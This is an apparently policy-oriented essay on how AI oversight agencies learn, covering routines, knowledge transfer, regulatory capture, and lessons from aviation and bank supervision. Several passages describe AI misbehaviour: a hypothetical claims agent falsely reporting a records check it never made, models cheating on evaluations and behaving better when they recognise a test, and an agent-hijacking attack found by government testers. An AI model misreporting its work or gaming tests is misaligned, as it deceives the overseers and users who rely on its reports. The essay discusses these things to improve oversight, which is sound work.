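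In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused British financial regulators of taking a risky "wait and see" approach to AI. The Treasury, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England rejected that description, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism* (2026). They replied that existing rules already apply to AI and that they would intervene in proportion to the risk. In her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, agreed with the committee that AI's effects would be broad and complex, but disagreed about the Bank's approach.

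The two sides could both be partly right, because waiting to write rules is different from waiting to learn. There are often good reasons to put off a rule until the technology's effects are clearer. But if the lockout argument is right, learning gets harder the longer it is delayed. A count of new rules doesn't show whether a regulator is putting off learning too, so one would have to ask what its staff are testing and reading in the meantime.

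### When experience stops helping

Long experience has not helped businesses in many cases. *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets* (Rothaermel and Hill, 2005) builds on a distinction that Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson drew in 1986 between competence-enhancing changes, which build on what established firms know, and competence-destroying changes, which require new skills and knowledge. Tushman and Anderson found that newcomers generally start competence-destroying changes and tend to benefit more from them than established firms do. If AI agents are such a change for overseers, an agency founded this year might be better placed than one with a long history.

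Electronic calculators are a standard example of competence-destroying change, because they made the skills of firms that built electromechanical ones worthless. But Cohen and Levinthal use the same case as evidence that learning is cumulative. The established firms had no background in electronics and could not easily acquire one. The firms that replaced them could be new to calculators, but they had to know electronics already. Competence-destroying change is therefore compatible with cumulative learning, if we look at an organization's knowledge rather than its age.

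Established organizations do not always lose, either. Rothaermel and Hill followed four industries through such changes over 26 years. Established firms became less profitable in computers after the personal computer arrived, and in steel after the electric arc furnace. They became more profitable in pharmaceuticals after biotechnology and in telecommunications after wireless telephony. Rothaermel and Hill argue that this is because established firms already had the specialized assets that a new drug or a wireless network needs, whereas anyone could buy what they needed to sell a personal computer. A firm's research capability also helped it more where specialized assets mattered.

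Profit is only distantly related to good judgment, and the comparison has only two industries on each side, so other explanations are possible. Still, older agencies have something like specialized assets in their inspection powers, reporting channels and working knowledge of what a court will accept. A new agency would take years to build these.

*From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access* compares firms' research performance after two moves away from chemotherapy in cancer drug discovery, one to small-molecule targeted drugs and one to large-molecule targeted drugs. Both moves made old skills equally obsolete. Established firms had access to every new skill they needed for small-molecule drugs, and they did not fall behind. For large-molecule drugs they lacked access to one necessary skill, and they fell behind only the newcomers that had it. For oversight, this suggests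 that an agency whose methods have become obsolete can recover if the new methods are public or for sale, but will have more trouble if only the developers know how to test their systems.

Experience can also do harm by making an inferior method look good, which Levitt and March call a competency trap. An organization gets good results from an inferior procedure, so it uses it more and gets better at it. It never practices the superior procedure enough to get good results from it. For instance, an inspectorate that has spent years auditing credit-scoring models can audit them quickly and defend the results. Its first attempts to test an AI agent will be slow and produce untidy findings. Anyone who compares the two methods after three months will prefer the old one, and may conclude that agents need no special attention.

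The competency trap, in which an organization keeps using a worse procedure because it has become good at it, is a good objection to the idea that prior knowledge always helps an organization read signals. Levitt and March think the trap tends to break when the new procedure is much better than the old one. But the organization has to notice that it is better, and an overseer gets little feedback on which of its judgments were wrong. They also note that the risk of being trapped is lower when an organization learns quickly within the new procedure, and higher when it learns quickly which of several procedures to favor. An agency would therefore do better to give a new method a year of real cases before comparing it with the old one. This doesn't help an agency that did not invest at all, since it has neither method.

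The premise that organizations invest according to what they expect to gain fits public bodies worst. A legislature can order a regulator to build an AI team even if its director sees no benefit in one. That removes one obstacle, but someone still has to decide what the team should study, and an uninformed agency will decide badly. Rebecca Henderson found a similar problem among makers of photolithographic alignment equipment, which semiconductor manufacturers use. According to *Underinvestment and incompetence as responses to radical innovation*, AcaWiki's summary of her study, established firms invested heavily in new technologies but got less out of them than newcomers did, partly because they failed to recognize what was radically new.

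Ordering a reluctant agency to learn about AI may still be worthwhile, because even a reluctant agency builds on what it has already learned. Even a poorly chosen first project leaves the agency with a few people who can choose the second one better. Lockout is probably less permanent for a public body than for a firm, if the public body's funding continues after a disappointing first year.

### Two agencies with the same budget

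Two hypothetical agencies with equal budgets must each decide whether insurers may let AI agents settle medical claims. One opened in 2016 and has spent ten years on older machine learning, mostly models that score loan applications or flag suspected fraud. The other opened this year. The table gives a judgment of how much of the older agency's knowledge is still useful.

| Kind of knowledge | What carries over | What staff have to learn afresh |
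|---|---|---|
| Statistics | How many trials a claim needs, and how to compare two failure rates | How to sample when one job takes hours and the vendor may change the model between trials |
| Test design | Keeping test material secret, and checking a grader against human judges | How to tell whether a system has recognized the test or found a way around it |
| Incident analysis | Reconstructing events, and separating causes from coincidences | How to trace a failure through hundreds of steps when a second run may go differently |
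| Explaining a decision | The habit of asking for reasons that someone can check | When an agent's written reasoning is a poor guide to how it reached its answer |
| Particular models | Almost nothing | Nearly everything |

The older agency starts well ahead on the first three rows, which cover what takes longest to learn. A new recruit can find out in a few weeks what the current models do, and must relearn this within months. Learning to suspect a test result takes much longer. Cohen and Levinthal cite a psychologist's suggestion that people who seem to have "learned to learn" may just have less left to learn, which would describe the older agency's staff.

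An older agency's advantage depends on how its staff learned. In another study that Cohen and Levinthal cite, almost all students learning to program wrote new programs by analogy with examples, and they did better the more they understood why the examples worked. An inspector who knows why an audit keeps test data separate from training data will see that an agent with web access might look up the answers. One who has only followed the audit manual will confirm that the data files are separate and move on. If most of the staff are like the second inspector, the older agency's experience is mainly a competency trap.

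The new agency has no old method to defend and can spend its whole budget on people who have worked with agents. It starts late, but it is not locked out in Cohen and Levinthal's sense, because its founders already believed that AI needed attention. It will, however, make some serious mistakes about evidence and procedure that the older agency made years ago. A third agency, with a long history in insurance and no experience of machine learning, would be worse off than either, since it might not see that the agents raise a new question.

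On balance, the older agency should reach a sound decision first if it frees some staff from loan models to work on agents. The result could easily be different if the people who understood why its audits worked have left, or if they are two statisticians whom the inspectors seldom consult.

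## How one person's knowledge becomes the institution's

For an expert's knowledge to affect an agency's decisions, other people have to act on it as a matter of course, including people who have never met the expert. Organizations manage this through routines, which are repeated and partly unwritten ways of doing things, such as working through an inspection checklist or showing a strange result to a colleague before reporting it. Lewin, Massini and Peeters (2008), in *The Configuration of Internal and External Practiced Routines of Absorptive Capacity*, describe routines as a form of organizational memory and note that people can carry one out without understanding the reasons for it. One expert's insight can therefore guide fifty inspectors who lack her training, but they may also keep following the routine after the reasons for it have disappeared.

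*An Organizational Learning Framework* (Crossan, Lane and White, 1999) describes four processes that turn an individual's insight into organizational routine. One person senses a pattern (intuiting) and puts it into words (interpreting). A group then reaches a shared understanding (integrating), and the organization builds that understanding into its procedures (institutionalizing). A finding can stall or change meaning at any step.

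### One finding, six steps

Suppose an agency tests an AI agent that settles medical insurance claims. Before approving a payment, the agent has to check the invoice against the hospital's records. When the records system doesn't respond, the agent sometimes writes that it has made the check and approves the claim. The delays in this example are invented to show how they add up.

First, a tester has to notice the false statement. If the claim happened to be valid, the run counts as a success, and the false statement appears only in the transcript, the log of everything the agent did. Testers who read a sample of transcripts every week might notice it within a week, while those who look only at the pass rate may never do so. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, had a similar problem with agents that cheat on tests. According to CAISI's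 *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, it had evaluated too many models on too many benchmarks for anyone to read every transcript, so it built an AI tool to search its old ones. The tool found examples of cheating that had been in CAISI's files before anyone there knew about them.

A colleague then has to confirm the finding, which takes two weeks. If the agent makes the false statement in one run out of twenty, a colleague who repeats the test ten times has a 60 percent chance of seeing nothing. She needs 59 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If she stops at ten, she will probably see nothing, dismiss the original result as a glitch, and take the finding no further.

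Managers hear about the problem at their next meeting, two weeks later. They have ten minutes for it, so the tester's three pages become one line: "agent unreliable when databases are slow." That sounds like a fault for the IT department to fix. The line omits the worrying part, that the agent reported a check it had not made.

The lawyers take four weeks to judge whether a false log entry breaches any duty when the payment itself was correct. They will look for an existing category that fits. If they choose record-keeping, the agency will ask for better logs without checking whether it can believe what the AI agent writes in them.

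A senior official takes another three weeks to decide that the vendor must correct the fault. The decision letter states what the vendor has to do but doesn't explain how the tester found the fault, so someone who tests a rival product next month has to work out the method again.

Finally, the test manual changes twelve weeks later, at its next scheduled revision. The new page requires testers to disconnect the records system and see what the agent writes. This catches one fault, but the more useful lesson, that testers should compare what an agent reports with what it did, may never reach the manual because it doesn't look like a test.

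The process takes 24 weeks, 12 of them after the decision, when everyone involved probably thinks the matter is settled. By the time the manual covers the agent's fault, the vendor could easily have replaced the agent.

The losses add up too. If each step has a 90 percent chance of passing on the essential point, and the losses are independent, the point survives all six steps 53 percent of the time. Making one step perfect raises this to 59 percent, while cutting two steps raises it to 66 percent. Reducing the number of handovers may therefore help more than writing better memos. Cohen and Levinthal expect more trouble where one unit just hands its work to the next. They cite research by Kim Clark and Takahiro Fujimoto, who found that the speed of product development depends heavily on how well units link their problem-solving. Here, a lawyer who started when the colleague began her repeat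 tests would finish at the same time as the managers, which saves four weeks. The lawyer would also hear about the false statement directly from the tester. However, some legal work would be wasted on findings that turn out to be glitches.

### Gatekeepers and shared language

Many findings start outside the agency, in a research paper or a developer's release notes, and reach it through a gatekeeper who follows such sources. Cohen and Levinthal warn that relying on a single gatekeeper may work badly when change is rapid and uncertain, because it is unclear where in the organization outside knowledge would be most useful. They advise exposing a fairly broad range of people to it instead.

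For example, a developer might announce that its agent now remembers earlier conversations. An agency's one AI specialist would probably tell the testers, who may need to clear the agent's memory between trials. But the person who needs to know most urgently could be a privacy lawyer who approved the product last year on the understanding that it stored nothing. The lawyer doesn't read release notes, and the specialist, who has never seen the approval, doesn't know to pass the news on.

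An institution can expose more people to AI without using more staff time, since ten people who each spend half a day a week following it use as many hours as one full-time gatekeeper. But half a day a week may not get anyone far beyond the headlines. Cohen and Levinthal mention the Japanese practice of moving research staff into marketing and manufacturing, often for several years. Few agencies could spare people for that long. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the specialist for difficult technical material and give a few people in other departments regular time to read and to talk to her.

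Colleagues also need a common vocabulary. A tester may use "failure" to mean a run in which the agent did not finish its task, while a lawyer may hear a breach of duty. Colleagues who have sorted out such differences work together faster. But Cohen and Levinthal distinguish an organization's inward-looking capacity, which lets its units understand one another, from its outward-looking capacity, which lets them take in knowledge from elsewhere. They think that a specialized language shared by everyone strengthens the first but weakens the second. They suggest that this may explain Ralph Katz and Thomas Allen's finding that the longer project groups had been together, the less they communicated with other groups and with outsiders. An AI testing team that has worked together for five years may have developed its shorthand around the faults of models that are no longer used.

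### Why good practice stays where it is

Even a practice that plainly works in one department may not spread to the next. Managers tend to blame motives such as jealousy between divisions, turf protection and resistance to change. *Exploring Internal Stickiness* (Szulanski, 1996) tested this belief on 122 transfers of 38 practices within eight companies, among them Chevron, Kaiser Permanente and Rank Xerox. The practices included software development procedures and a cost accounting method. Szulanski sent questionnaires to the unit that had the practice, the unit adopting it and a third party, and received 271 replies.

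The questionnaires covered difficulties at each stage of a transfer and nine possible barriers. Szulanski then found the weighted combination of barriers most closely related to the difficulties. The recipient's lack of absorptive capacity had the largest weight, 0.53. Causal ambiguity, meaning that nobody knows exactly why the practice works, had a weight of 0.34, and an arduous relationship between the two units had 0.33. The recipient's lack of motivation had 0.18, and the source's only 0.05.

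The three largest barriers remained the largest when Szulanski repeated the analysis with more of the replies, but the smaller weights were less stable. The study is correlational, and it includes few abandoned transfers because they were hard to find. Those may be the cases in which somebody was unwilling. Szulanski also counts a poor relationship as a knowledge barrier, on the grounds that knowledge travels through relationships, but two units that find each other difficult may not want to help. Even so, lack of absorptive capacity is the largest barrier by a wide margin. An inspectorate that wants its regional offices to adopt a new test for AI agents should probably spend more on teaching them than on rewarding them.

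In companies, causal ambiguity arises partly from skills that people cannot put into words and partly from features of the new setting that nobody has understood. In AI oversight, the system under test adds to it. Kevin Zandermann of the Tony Blair Institute, writing in UNESCO's *Pathways on Capacity Building for AI Supervisory Authorities* (2025), notes that the behaviour of deep learning systems emerges from training processes that are often opaque even to their developers.

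Suppose the tester found the fault in the claims agent by cutting off the records system halfway through a long batch of claims. She does not know whether the length of the batch, the timing, or the wording of her instructions mattered. If a regional office then tries a shorter batch and does not see the fault, it cannot tell whether the fault is absent or its test missed it.

Lewin and colleagues describe "copy exact," a remedy that Szulanski later proposed with Sidney Winter. The recipient reproduces every part of the practice and changes nothing until the copy works. Intel has used this method to transfer manufacturing processes between plants. It suits AI testing less well, because the vendor may replace the model while the regional office is still learning the procedure. An exact copy of the test may then find nothing, even though the new model makes the same false statement under slightly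 different conditions. The office could first reproduce the original result on the old model, to check that it has learned the method, and then vary one condition at a time on the new one. The agency would need to arrange continued access to the old model with the vendor in advance.

### What governments do with their lessons

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 13 AI purchases in its 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*. The purchases were made by the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and by the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government. The White House budget office had told agencies to share their knowledge through an online repository, but none of the four agencies was systematically collecting lessons to put in it, because their policies did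 not require them to.

The Department of Veterans Affairs tried a system for detecting signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey responses, but dropped it in January 2023 because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. Officials did not document what they had learned, although the department had several other AI purchases related to suicide prevention.

Staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) found that a system for assessing disaster damage from aerial images had difficulty distinguishing types of dwelling. They also expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They gave the vendor suggestions for improving accuracy but did not document them for their colleagues, so the vendor may well have learned more than FEMA did. FEMA then kept the vendor for another 12 months and has since retired the system.

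Lessons survived within individual projects. Staff on Maven, a military program that picks out possible targets in images, found that their early contracts were too vague to hold vendors to weekly deliveries, so they wrote more precise requirements into later ones. GSA reused terms that had worked in earlier purchases when it set up USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to chatbots. Because these lessons went into contracts, they could affect the next purchase even if nobody looked for them.

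GAO recommended that all four agencies require staff to collect lessons and submit them to the repository. The agencies agreed, but in July 2026 GAO still listed all four recommendations as open. The recommendation is sensible but may achieve less than GAO hopes, because someone in another office still has to find a lesson, understand it and be in a position to use it. Officials at every agency GAO studied said they had too little access to technical experts, and staff on one veterans' benefits project struggled even to set criteria for choosing a vendor. Szulanski's results suggest that staff in this position would find it hard to use a colleague's advice, even if they wanted to. Officials also asked for vetted contract terms, which take less expertise to use.

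Lessons about contracts can also arrive late because, as leaders at Veterans Affairs told GAO, an ordinary contract can take two years to award. A lesson from one purchase may first affect a product several generations newer. GAO's 13 cases are not a representative sample, and GAO did not show that a written lesson would have changed any particular purchase. But officials at all the agencies reported that they had to work out how to buy AI on their own.

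GAO's *Federal Regulation* (2024) reports that some regulators in the European Union, Britain and Japan did more to build knowledge, particularly with industry and academia, than the American agencies GAO examined. Europe is now training the authorities that will enforce the AI Act. In an EU-funded project, UNESCO and the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure help national and regional authorities develop the competence to supervise AI. The volume from UNESCO's May 2025 expert meeting in Paris describes networks in which authorities learn from one another, such as the European Working Group of Competent Authorities on AI. In his chapter, Zandermann proposes that authorities also keep "evidence libraries" of precedents, failures and corrective actions.

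The volume collects its contributors' experience and proposals, so it is better evidence of what supervisors want than of what training achieves. A network directly teaches only the people who attend, and each of them becomes a gatekeeper for their own authority. Zandermann suggests that authorities new to the subject begin by designating oversight leads and building case libraries. A small authority that designates only one lead will rely on a single gatekeeper, which Cohen and Levinthal warn against, and could lose the knowledge when that person changes jobs. It might do better to send an inspector and a lawyer to the same meetings, since each could explain the material to a different department.

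### Routines that slow learning and routines that help it

Someone might object that routines are why bureaucracies learn slowly, because an agency that turns every finding into a procedure will end up with a thick manual and inspectors who follow it without thinking. Competency traps support this view, and Cohen and Levinthal add that an organization that concentrates on one kind of activity may lose some of its variety of background.

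Szulanski expected transfers to be harder where recipients were poor at keeping new practices in use, but they were slightly easier. He suggests that his measure of this ability, four to eight months after a unit started using a new practice, partly reflected how firmly the old practice was established, and people had to unlearn the old practice first. Adding a page to a test manual will therefore change little if inspectors' habits, deadlines and forms all still suit the old test.

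People who handle ordinary cases by routine have more time and attention for unusual ones, and they need a regular pattern to recognize a departure from it. An agency that designed a new test for every model could not easily tell whether a surprising score came from the model or the test. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs leading models through a set of performance tests and tracks the results over time, partly to judge whether new versions justify their often much higher prices.

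Lewin and colleagues offer a way to tell useful routines from harmful ones (they published a later version of their paper in 2011 as *Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines*). External routines find and acquire outside knowledge. Internal routines generate ideas, choose among them, spread good practice, and review and update what the organization does. They expect early, successful adopters of new practices to have internal and external routines that fit together well.

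Some of the examples from Lewin and colleagues show that a fixed routine can produce change. When Banc One, an American bank, absorbed other banks, its staff had to turn each problem into a specific task for improving the procedure, so that the next merger would not repeat it. Intel had a rule that shifted resources each year toward its more profitable businesses, which partly explains how it moved from memory chips to microprocessors. These companies are well known because they did well, and Lewin and colleagues did not check whether less successful firms had similar routines.

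Routines slow an overseer down most when they determine in advance what it can find, as with a closed list of faults or a pass mark applied without checking how models reached their scores. A fixed test is useful for comparing models over time, but harmful if testers do nothing else. Other routines give testers regular chances to notice the unexpected. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends reviewing transcripts, which can expose cheating as well as simpler faults in the tools or tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute increasingly reviews transcripts alongside pass rates, according to *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*.

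A second useful kind works like Banc One's. Whenever testers report a surprise, one named person has two weeks to change the manual or explain in writing why not. In the claims example, this would cut ten weeks from the slowest step. The manual would also change often, so inspectors would need to keep track of which version they had used for each product, and vendors could complain that rivals had faced an easier test.

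Even good routines can become mechanical. A tester who has to read twenty transcripts every Friday may soon start skimming them. The agency can check for this by occasionally adding a transcript with a known fault and recording whether anyone reports it and how many weeks the report takes to reach the lawyers.

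## Learning from the companies under oversight

The companies that build the newest AI models know more about them than anyone else does, so an oversight body has to learn largely from the companies it judges. How well it learns depends on the company as well as on the oversight body, so the same body may learn more easily from one company than from another.

### Learning depends on the pair

In 1998 Peter Lane and Michael Lubatkin introduced the term "relative absorptive capacity" for one particular organization's ability to learn from another. They expected a "student" firm to learn more from a "teacher" firm if the two were alike in what they knew, in how they organized and paid their people, and in their "dominant logic", roughly their sense of which problems matter.

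They tested this on research alliances between pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies. Five similarities between partners were associated with more learning. The table adds what each similarity would mean for an AI overseer, and a judgment of how much independence the overseer would lose.

| Similarity between the firms | Equivalent for an AI overseer | Cost in independence |
|---|---|---|
| Basic scientific knowledge | Staff trained in machine learning and statistics | Small |
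| Research communities | Staff who attend the developers' conferences and publish alongside their researchers | Moderate, because a community also decides which questions are interesting |
| How formal lower managers' work is | Fewer written procedures and approvals | Moderate, because an agency needs records to defend its decisions |
| How centralized research is | Research decisions made at a similar level | Small |
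| Pay practices | Bonuses or shares like those at developers | Large, if pay depends on the industry's success |

Lane and Lubatkin's measures of similarity explained differences in learning better than R&D spending did. Volberda, Foss and Lyles (2009), in *Absorbing the Concept of Absorptive Capacity*, likewise conclude that similarity between firms matters more than R&D when knowledge passes from one to the other. For an overseer, this suggests that a larger research budget may help less than hiring people with the same basic training as the developers.

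More similarity isn't always better, however. In *The temporal effects of relative and firm-level absorptive capacity on interorganizational learning*, Schildt, Keil and Maula (2012) used patents that cite a partner's patents as a sign of learning. They found that technological similarity helped only modestly at the start of an alliance, but that a moderate degree of similarity helped much more later.

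These studies may make learning look easier than it is for an overseer. Partners in an alliance have agreed to share knowledge, but a developer may have reasons to keep some of it from a regulator. The studies also measured how much the student learned, but an overseer must also be able to conclude that the teacher is wrong.

Suppose an agency hires ten researchers from leading developers and gives them the tools they used there. They will quickly understand a developer's technical report, but they will probably also share the developer's view of which risks are serious and how much evidence is enough. An agency staffed only by lawyers and inspectors would be free of those views, but might not understand the report well enough to notice them in it.

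Volberda and colleagues criticize researchers for assuming that more absorptive capacity is always better, when building it also has drawbacks. For an overseer, one drawback is a loss of independence. But some of the similarities that help an overseer learn from a company threaten its independence more than others. Someone can learn machine learning at a university or a hospital, for example, without adopting a developer's priorities. However, few people outside the leading companies have worked on the largest models, so an agency that wants that experience will end up hiring mostly from the companies it oversees.

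### Corrupt capture and shared assumptions

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward the industry's own. In corrupt capture, officials favor a company because they expect something in return, such as a well-paid job. In what the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture, officials sincerely come to see matters as the industry does. Kwak argues that this happens when officials identify with people in the industry, look up to them, or spend a lot of time with them.

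A rule that bars officials from joining a company soon after judging it may deter corrupt capture, but it does nothing about honest officials who believe that only developers can understand their own systems. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, expressed that belief in 2023 when he said nobody in government could get AI regulation right. An agency that accepts his view has a reason to leave the hardest judgments to the companies. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2023) replied that such statements were close to hyperbole, since several federal offices already employed technologists who knew machine learning well.

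Critics usually point to career moves as evidence of capture. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, lists former officials' ties to the industry in *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026). Dardari argues in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), written for the same group, that such hiring helps companies get lax regulation and lucrative contracts. That may be true, but a list of career moves cannot show that anyone decided a case differently.

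Research on other regulators is mixed on whether the prospect of industry jobs makes officials lenient. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that the extra patents seemed to be of lower quality, which looks like favoritism. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi traced the careers of American bank regulators and found that more of them left for private jobs when enforcement was intense. If banks used jobs to reward leniency, one would expect fewer to leave at those times. The results fit better with the idea that people join a regulator partly to learn rules that banks will later pay them to understand.

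The most direct evidence on AI is Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?*, an October 2026 study of 27 former federal chief AI officers. It found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers and seldom redirected them. Travis Hoppe, the first chief AI officer at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, now has the same title at the company GroundVue, according to GovCIO Media's *A Former CDC AI Chief's Advice for Navigating Careers Beyond Government*. Two other senior officials' moves show how close government and its suppliers can be. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, is going back to the software company Palantir (Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley, 2026), and the former acting head of the General Services Administration went to the AI company C3 AI (Alms, 2025).

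The Brookings finding is some evidence against the idea that these jobs lure people into industry. But chief AI officers mainly manage their own agencies' use of technology. The Agriculture Department's officer, for example, is responsible for helping it fully use its data, according to GovCIO Media's *The CAIOs Leading Responsible AI Development Across Government*. Such officers can influence what an agency buys, but they rarely judge a developer on the public's behalf. A steady career also doesn't rule out sharing industry's assumptions, since someone who comes from a supplier and returns to it may have thought like a supplier throughout. Ordinary pay differences could also explain many departures. According to Axios, when agencies were first appointing these officers, a federal one could earn at most $212,100, while the private-sector median was about $300,000.

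### What the FAA could not check on the 737 MAX

Aircraft certification shows how an overseer can lose the ability to check a company without anyone intending it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do some certification work on its behalf. By the time Boeing developed the 737 MAX, a few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees in this program. The arrangement makes sense because Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best and the FAA can save its own experts for whatever is new or risky, but the FAA has to be able to recognize which work that is.

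The MAX had a new flight-control function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. In the original design it could move the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight testing Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees so that the system would also work at low speed. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and a false reading could set it off repeatedly. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

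The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the increase in MCAS's power, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training said they did not. In 2019, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The FAA could check that Boeing had submitted the required documents, but not whether the safety analysis in them still described the aircraft.

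The analysis also assumed that pilots would react to a fault within seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and called the result catastrophic. According to a 2020 House committee report, Boeing did not tell the FAA about this result. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury acquitted the only one prosecutors charged. The FAA's ignorance was therefore only part of the cause. But an FAA engineer who had worked through the design would have had a reason to ask how quickly real pilots responded, regardless of what Boeing disclosed.

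Congress still allows the FAA to delegate certification to manufacturers, but since December 2020 the agency has had to review the assumptions about human behavior behind a critical new design feature before delegating that feature's certification.

### Banks that measured their own risk

Under the first international capital rules, from 1988, banks had to fund part of each loan with capital, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The required capital was 8 percent of the loan multiplied by a risk weight. Ordinary company loans had a weight of 100 percent, so a bank needed $8 of capital for a $100 loan, however safe the borrower was. Basel II, which regulators agreed on in 2004, let large banks use their own models to estimate how likely a borrower was to default and, in the advanced version, how much the bank would then lose. A formula turned these estimates into a risk weight.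 With a weight of 40 percent, the bank needed $3.20 of capital for the same $100 loan.

Supervisors relied on banks' own estimates of default risk because the banks had the loan records and the specialists. But lower estimates let banks hold less capital, which usually raised returns for shareholders. Supervisors had to approve the models, and it was hard to show that one was wrong. Suppose a bank expects 1 loan in 1,000 to default each year, and the true rate is 2 in 1,000. Even if defaults are independent, a supervisor who looks at one year of results for 1,000 loans has a 41 percent chance of seeing at most one default, and would have no reason to object. In practice defaults cluster in recessions, so several good years may add little evidence.

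In 2013, the Basel Committee asked 32 banks to assess the risk of the same hypothetical loans. Most banks' answers would have moved a 10 percent capital ratio by less than one percentage point, but some outliers' answers would have moved it by as much as two. Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig found that German banks using their own models systematically understated risk, and understated it more when they had more to gain.

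A supervisor can spot outliers by comparing banks, but not an error that all of them make. If every bank's data come from a period of rising house prices, their mortgage models may agree closely and all be too optimistic. A supervisor who learned risk modeling from the banks may well make the same mistake.

Most American commercial banks had not yet adopted Basel II when the 2008 financial crisis began, so it was not the main cause. Still, in 2017 the Basel Committee decided to limit how much banks could gain from using their own models. Once the change fully applies, a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5 percent of what the standard formulas give. The floor is crude, but supervisors can check it without understanding the bank's models. An AI overseer could set a similar rule, such as requiring a person to confirm every insurance denial above a certain amount, however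 good the developer's test results are.

### Auditors and voluntary testing

Outside auditors can compare developers because they examine several. METR could tell that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often on its software tasks only because it had run other companies' models in the same setup. But confidentiality agreements usually keep auditors from pooling what they learn. An auditor who finds that one company's model behaves better when it recognizes a test will know to look for this at the next company, but may not be free to warn a regulator or another auditor. In aviation, NASA collects confidential incident reports and removes the names before sharing them. This would be harder in AI because there are so few leading developers that readers could often guess which company a report was about.

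Auditors also have less reason to be strict when the company they audit chooses and pays them. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in a two-year experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less. Rechecking an AI audit would be harder, but a second team could rerun a sample of tests if the developer kept the same model available.

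METR avoids part of this problem by not taking payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. It still depends on developers for access. When it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it could read the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI answered a list of questions about what METR could not observe, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published. METR saw more at Anthropic in 2026, but Anthropic's redactions kept much of the evidence from readers. Auditors are getting deeper access, but developers still control much of what the public learns.

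Several recent proposals would make access depend less on companies' goodwill. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues called for legal protection for outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith, and for a shared system for sending their reports to every affected developer. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, defines four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. With these levels, readers could at least know what "audited" means in a given case. Legislators have been more cautious. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators, but legislators removed a requirement for independent audits before passing it.

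Governments have mostly relied on voluntary testing agreements. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American testing institute access to major new models before and after release. In 2025, the institute's security specialists found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. They built an attack that combined these flaws with a method of hijacking AI agents, and it worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within a day. The testers found what the developer had missed partly because they had a different kind of expertise. This fits a suggestion, cited by Volberda and colleagues, that links between dissimilar organizations may bring more new knowledge.

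But a developer can end a voluntary agreement, so testers have a reason to avoid offending it. Under its latest name, the institute is also meant to be the industry's main contact point in the US government and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The FAA had a similar double role, overseeing aviation and promoting it, until Congress removed the second duty in 1996. The institute depends less on developers' goodwill when they publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model works. For example, it assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone could download and test.

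### Ways to depend less on developers

Legal powers to compel information give a regulator access, but *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) points out that a regulator can require transparency and still be unable to tell whether a system is transparent. JPMorgan Chase's "London Whale" losses are an example from banking. In January 2012 the bank told its federal supervisor that a new model would sharply reduce the measured risk of a trading portfolio, and the supervisor did not ask why. The portfolio lost about $6 billion that year, and the bank later found spreadsheet errors in the model. An agency would learn more from the power to rerun and vary a developer's tests than from the right to receive longer reports.

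Secondments, in which someone works temporarily at another organization, teach skills that are hard to write down. An agency tester who spends six months with a developer's evaluation team would see which results the team distrusts and why. She might also return with friends at the company and a more forgiving view of it. The agency could reduce this risk by keeping her off decisions about that developer for a while. It could also arrange secondments with universities or hospitals, whose staff know machine learning but see different failures than developers do.

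Publicly funded research gives an overseer knowledge that no developer has selected for it. It also builds the basic scientific background that helped the drug companies in Lane and Lubatkin's study, with little loss of independence. Its main weakness is that researchers cannot study models they have no access to, and findings from open-weight models may not hold for the newest private ones. An agency therefore needs both public research and the information it compels developers to hand over, with the research providing the background to interpret that information.

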